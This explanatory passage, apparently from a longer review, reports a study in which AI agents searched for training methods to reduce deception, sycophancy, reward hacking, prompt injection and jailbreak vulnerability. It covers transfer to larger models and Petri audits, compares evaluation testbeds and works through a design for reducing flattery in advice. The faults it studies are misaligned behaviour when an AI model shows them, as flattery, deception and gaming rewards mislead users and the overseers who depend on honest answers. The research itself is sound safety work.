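A study from August 2026 tested transfer in several ways at once. Chen, Wen and Kirchner, in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, had agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 look for ways to train away ten faults, including deception, sycophancy and reward hacking. For each fault, five agents worked in parallel for up to 48 hours on a small open model. They proposed a training method, ran it for about half an hour and received scores on three to five benchmarks:

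gap closed = (score − untrained score) / (perfect score − untrained score)

The measure resembles performance gap recovered, but its ceiling is a perfect score instead of the best result training can achieve. The agents tried to raise the geometric mean across benchmarks, which penalizes uneven progress. A method that closes 80%, 80% and 10% of three gaps has an ordinary average of 57% but a geometric mean of 40%.

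According to Anthropic, the best methods closed between 26% (for sycophancy) and 96% of the gap. For all ten faults, the top method also improved scores on a benchmark the agents had never seen. The sycophancy benchmark tested whether the model accepted a false premise when a user kept insisting on it.

Chen and colleagues then chose one leading method for each fault and tried it on models 1.8 to 4.7 times larger, and the improvement persisted. They also tested the methods with Petri, a tool in which one model invents scenarios and talks to the model under test over several turns, and a judge scores the tested model's behaviour. Nearly all the faults became less severe. Petri is a cleaner test than the unseen benchmark because the researchers had used that benchmark to choose the methods.

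Using several benchmarks seems to have been essential. When agents worked on prompt injection (hidden instructions in material that a model reads) with only one benchmark, their best method closed 71% of that gap, but on two other benchmarks for the same fault it closed 2% and −12%, the negative figure meaning that the model got worse. Three similar teams working on jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's refusals) also made almost no progress on average on tests they had not optimized for.

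Higher benchmark scores predicted better Petri results only up to a point. For deception, where lower Petri scores are better, the untrained model scored 7.5, a method near the middle of the agents' ranking scored 5.4, and the top method scored 5.7. Malik and colleagues found the same pattern with reward models. The benchmark distinguished bad models from decent ones but couldn't identify the best among the decent ones. Chen and colleagues examined only four methods for each of two faults, so they cannot tell whether Petri results stop improving near the middle of the ranking.

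The fixes may also have weakened general abilities. The researchers rejected methods that clearly did so, but their test could miss drops of up to about 11 to 13 points. Measured instruction-following fell for all ten winning methods, by 9.5 to 12 points in five cases.

In a separate run, Claude Sonnet 5 agents wrote training data for an early checkpoint of the more capable Claude Opus 4.8, taken before most of its alignment training. They tried more than 50 solutions in about 60 hours. The best used about 2,400 examples and closed 65% of the gap to a perfect Petri score, compared with 72% for the released model. The agents optimized directly for the Petri score, so this result does not show that the gains carry over to an unseen test.

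Chen and colleagues limit their conclusions to faults that benchmarks or automated audits can measure, and some faults are too new or too rare to have a benchmark. They say the results may not extend to open-ended research that is hard to supervise. They also did not test whether the improvements survive extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks, which a production model would normally undergo.

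The weak-to-strong method that Anthropic tried on Claude Sonnet 4 produced no measurable gain, whereas Sonnet 5's data brought the Opus checkpoint close to the released model. This is probably mainly because the Opus run required much less transfer. Sonnet 5 searched for a solution on the model it was trying to fix, using the same test that would be used to judge its success. The weak-to-strong method had to carry over from small models and other data.

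The tasks differed as well. The Opus checkpoint had missed most of its alignment training, so it had much room to improve. Even a model that often flatters people can usually give a candid answer, so training may only have had to make candid answers more common. The weak-to-strong method depended on firm preferences that Sonnet 4 did not show. A more direct comparison would apply the fixes found on small models unchanged to a production model, but the August study does not report one.

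### The six testbeds side by side

| Testbed | What replaces the answer key | Target it resembles | Main measurement weakness | Question it suits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden-answer experiments | A known answer, withheld from training | Supervising a model that knows more than its supervisor | A capable model can find the answer without using the supervision | Can a method overcome wrong labels? |
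| Debate about a hidden text | A known answer, withheld from the judge | Relying on a better-informed adviser | Verified quotations can settle questions that argument could not | Does hearing an opponent help a judge who lacks information? |
| Creative writing | Expert comparisons, readers' votes or a strong model's scores | Drafting and editing to an expert's taste | The references disagree, and model judges reward length and polish | How much can a model learn from a few expert critiques? |
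| Personalization | The user's own withheld choices | An assistant for people with different tastes | Users are inconsistent, and personal data add little | Can a method learn from sparse, noisy feedback? |
| Open-ended advice | Rubrics, crowd verdicts or later outcomes | Guidance on health, work or relationships | Models can game rubrics, and outcomes are slow and noisy | Does training for approval make advice worse? |
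| Expert research judgment | Expert agreement or later results | Choosing which experiments to run | Labels are few, and experts may share errors | Can a model correct experts instead of copying them? |

Creative writing and personalization would make a weak pair of test domains because success in both depends on what people like. A method could succeed in both by making answers more pleasing without making them more accurate. A hidden-answer experiment would expose this problem.

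### A worked choice: reducing flattery in advice

Suppose a researcher wants to stop a model from flattering people who ask about their personal conflicts. Her method adds a critic, a second model that generates arguments against the user's position before a reward model scores the answer. She trains one copy of the original model with this method and another with ordinary training on users' immediate ratings, then compares the two.

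One proxy is a hidden-answer experiment. Users ask factual questions and say what they believe the answers are, and half of these beliefs are correct. The training ratings come from people who tend to prefer agreement, while the answer key stays hidden. The experiment measures accuracy well, but it differs from the target domain. A model could learn to correct a date without learning to tell someone that they treated a friend badly.

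Her second proxy uses posts from r/AmITheAsshole that are newer than the model's training data, half by writers the crowd blamed and half by writers it cleared. These posts are much closer to the target domain, but the verdicts reflect one forum's norms. The errors in the two proxies have different causes, so the same bad method is unlikely to score well on both.

The sycophancy experiments by Chen and colleagues show why one proxy would not be enough. When the researchers restricted agents to imitation training on public data, the best method closed 41% of the gap on a test of flattering feedback but less than 2% on a test built from conflict posts.

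The researcher must also make sure that the model has not simply become harsher. She therefore averages its accuracy on the two kinds of post, as in these invented results:

| | Writer at fault, model agrees with crowd | Writer not at fault, model agrees with crowd | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 50% | 80% | 65% |
| Critic reduces flattery | 64% | 78% | 71% |
| Critic makes the model harsher | 65% | 65% | 65% |

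In the last two rows, the model blames writers who were at fault about equally often. In the last row, it has also started blaming people who did nothing wrong, which only the average shows. The factual questions are scored the same way, by averaging accuracy for users who were right and users who were wrong.

Before training, she writes down that the critic should raise the average by at least 5 points in both proxies. With 1,000 posts of each kind, the measured difference between two models is accurate to within about 3 points, so a 5-point gain would be detectable. She trains each version three times because a single run might do well by chance. She may adjust the method using the factual questions, but she looks at the crowd's verdicts only once, when the method is final.

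A gain of less than 5 points on the conflict posts counts against the method, even if it does well on the factual questions. It would suggest that the critic teaches the model to defend facts but not to give unwelcome advice. If only the conflict posts improve, the model may have learned the forum's norms. In that case, she would not recommend the method without testing it against another reference, such as users' ratings a month later. She also decides in advance that lower immediate ratings will not count against the critic, because people in earlier experiments preferred the flattering model.

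If the critic passes both tests, she has good reason to pay for a trial in which people are randomly assigned to one of the two models and report weeks later what happened in their conflicts.
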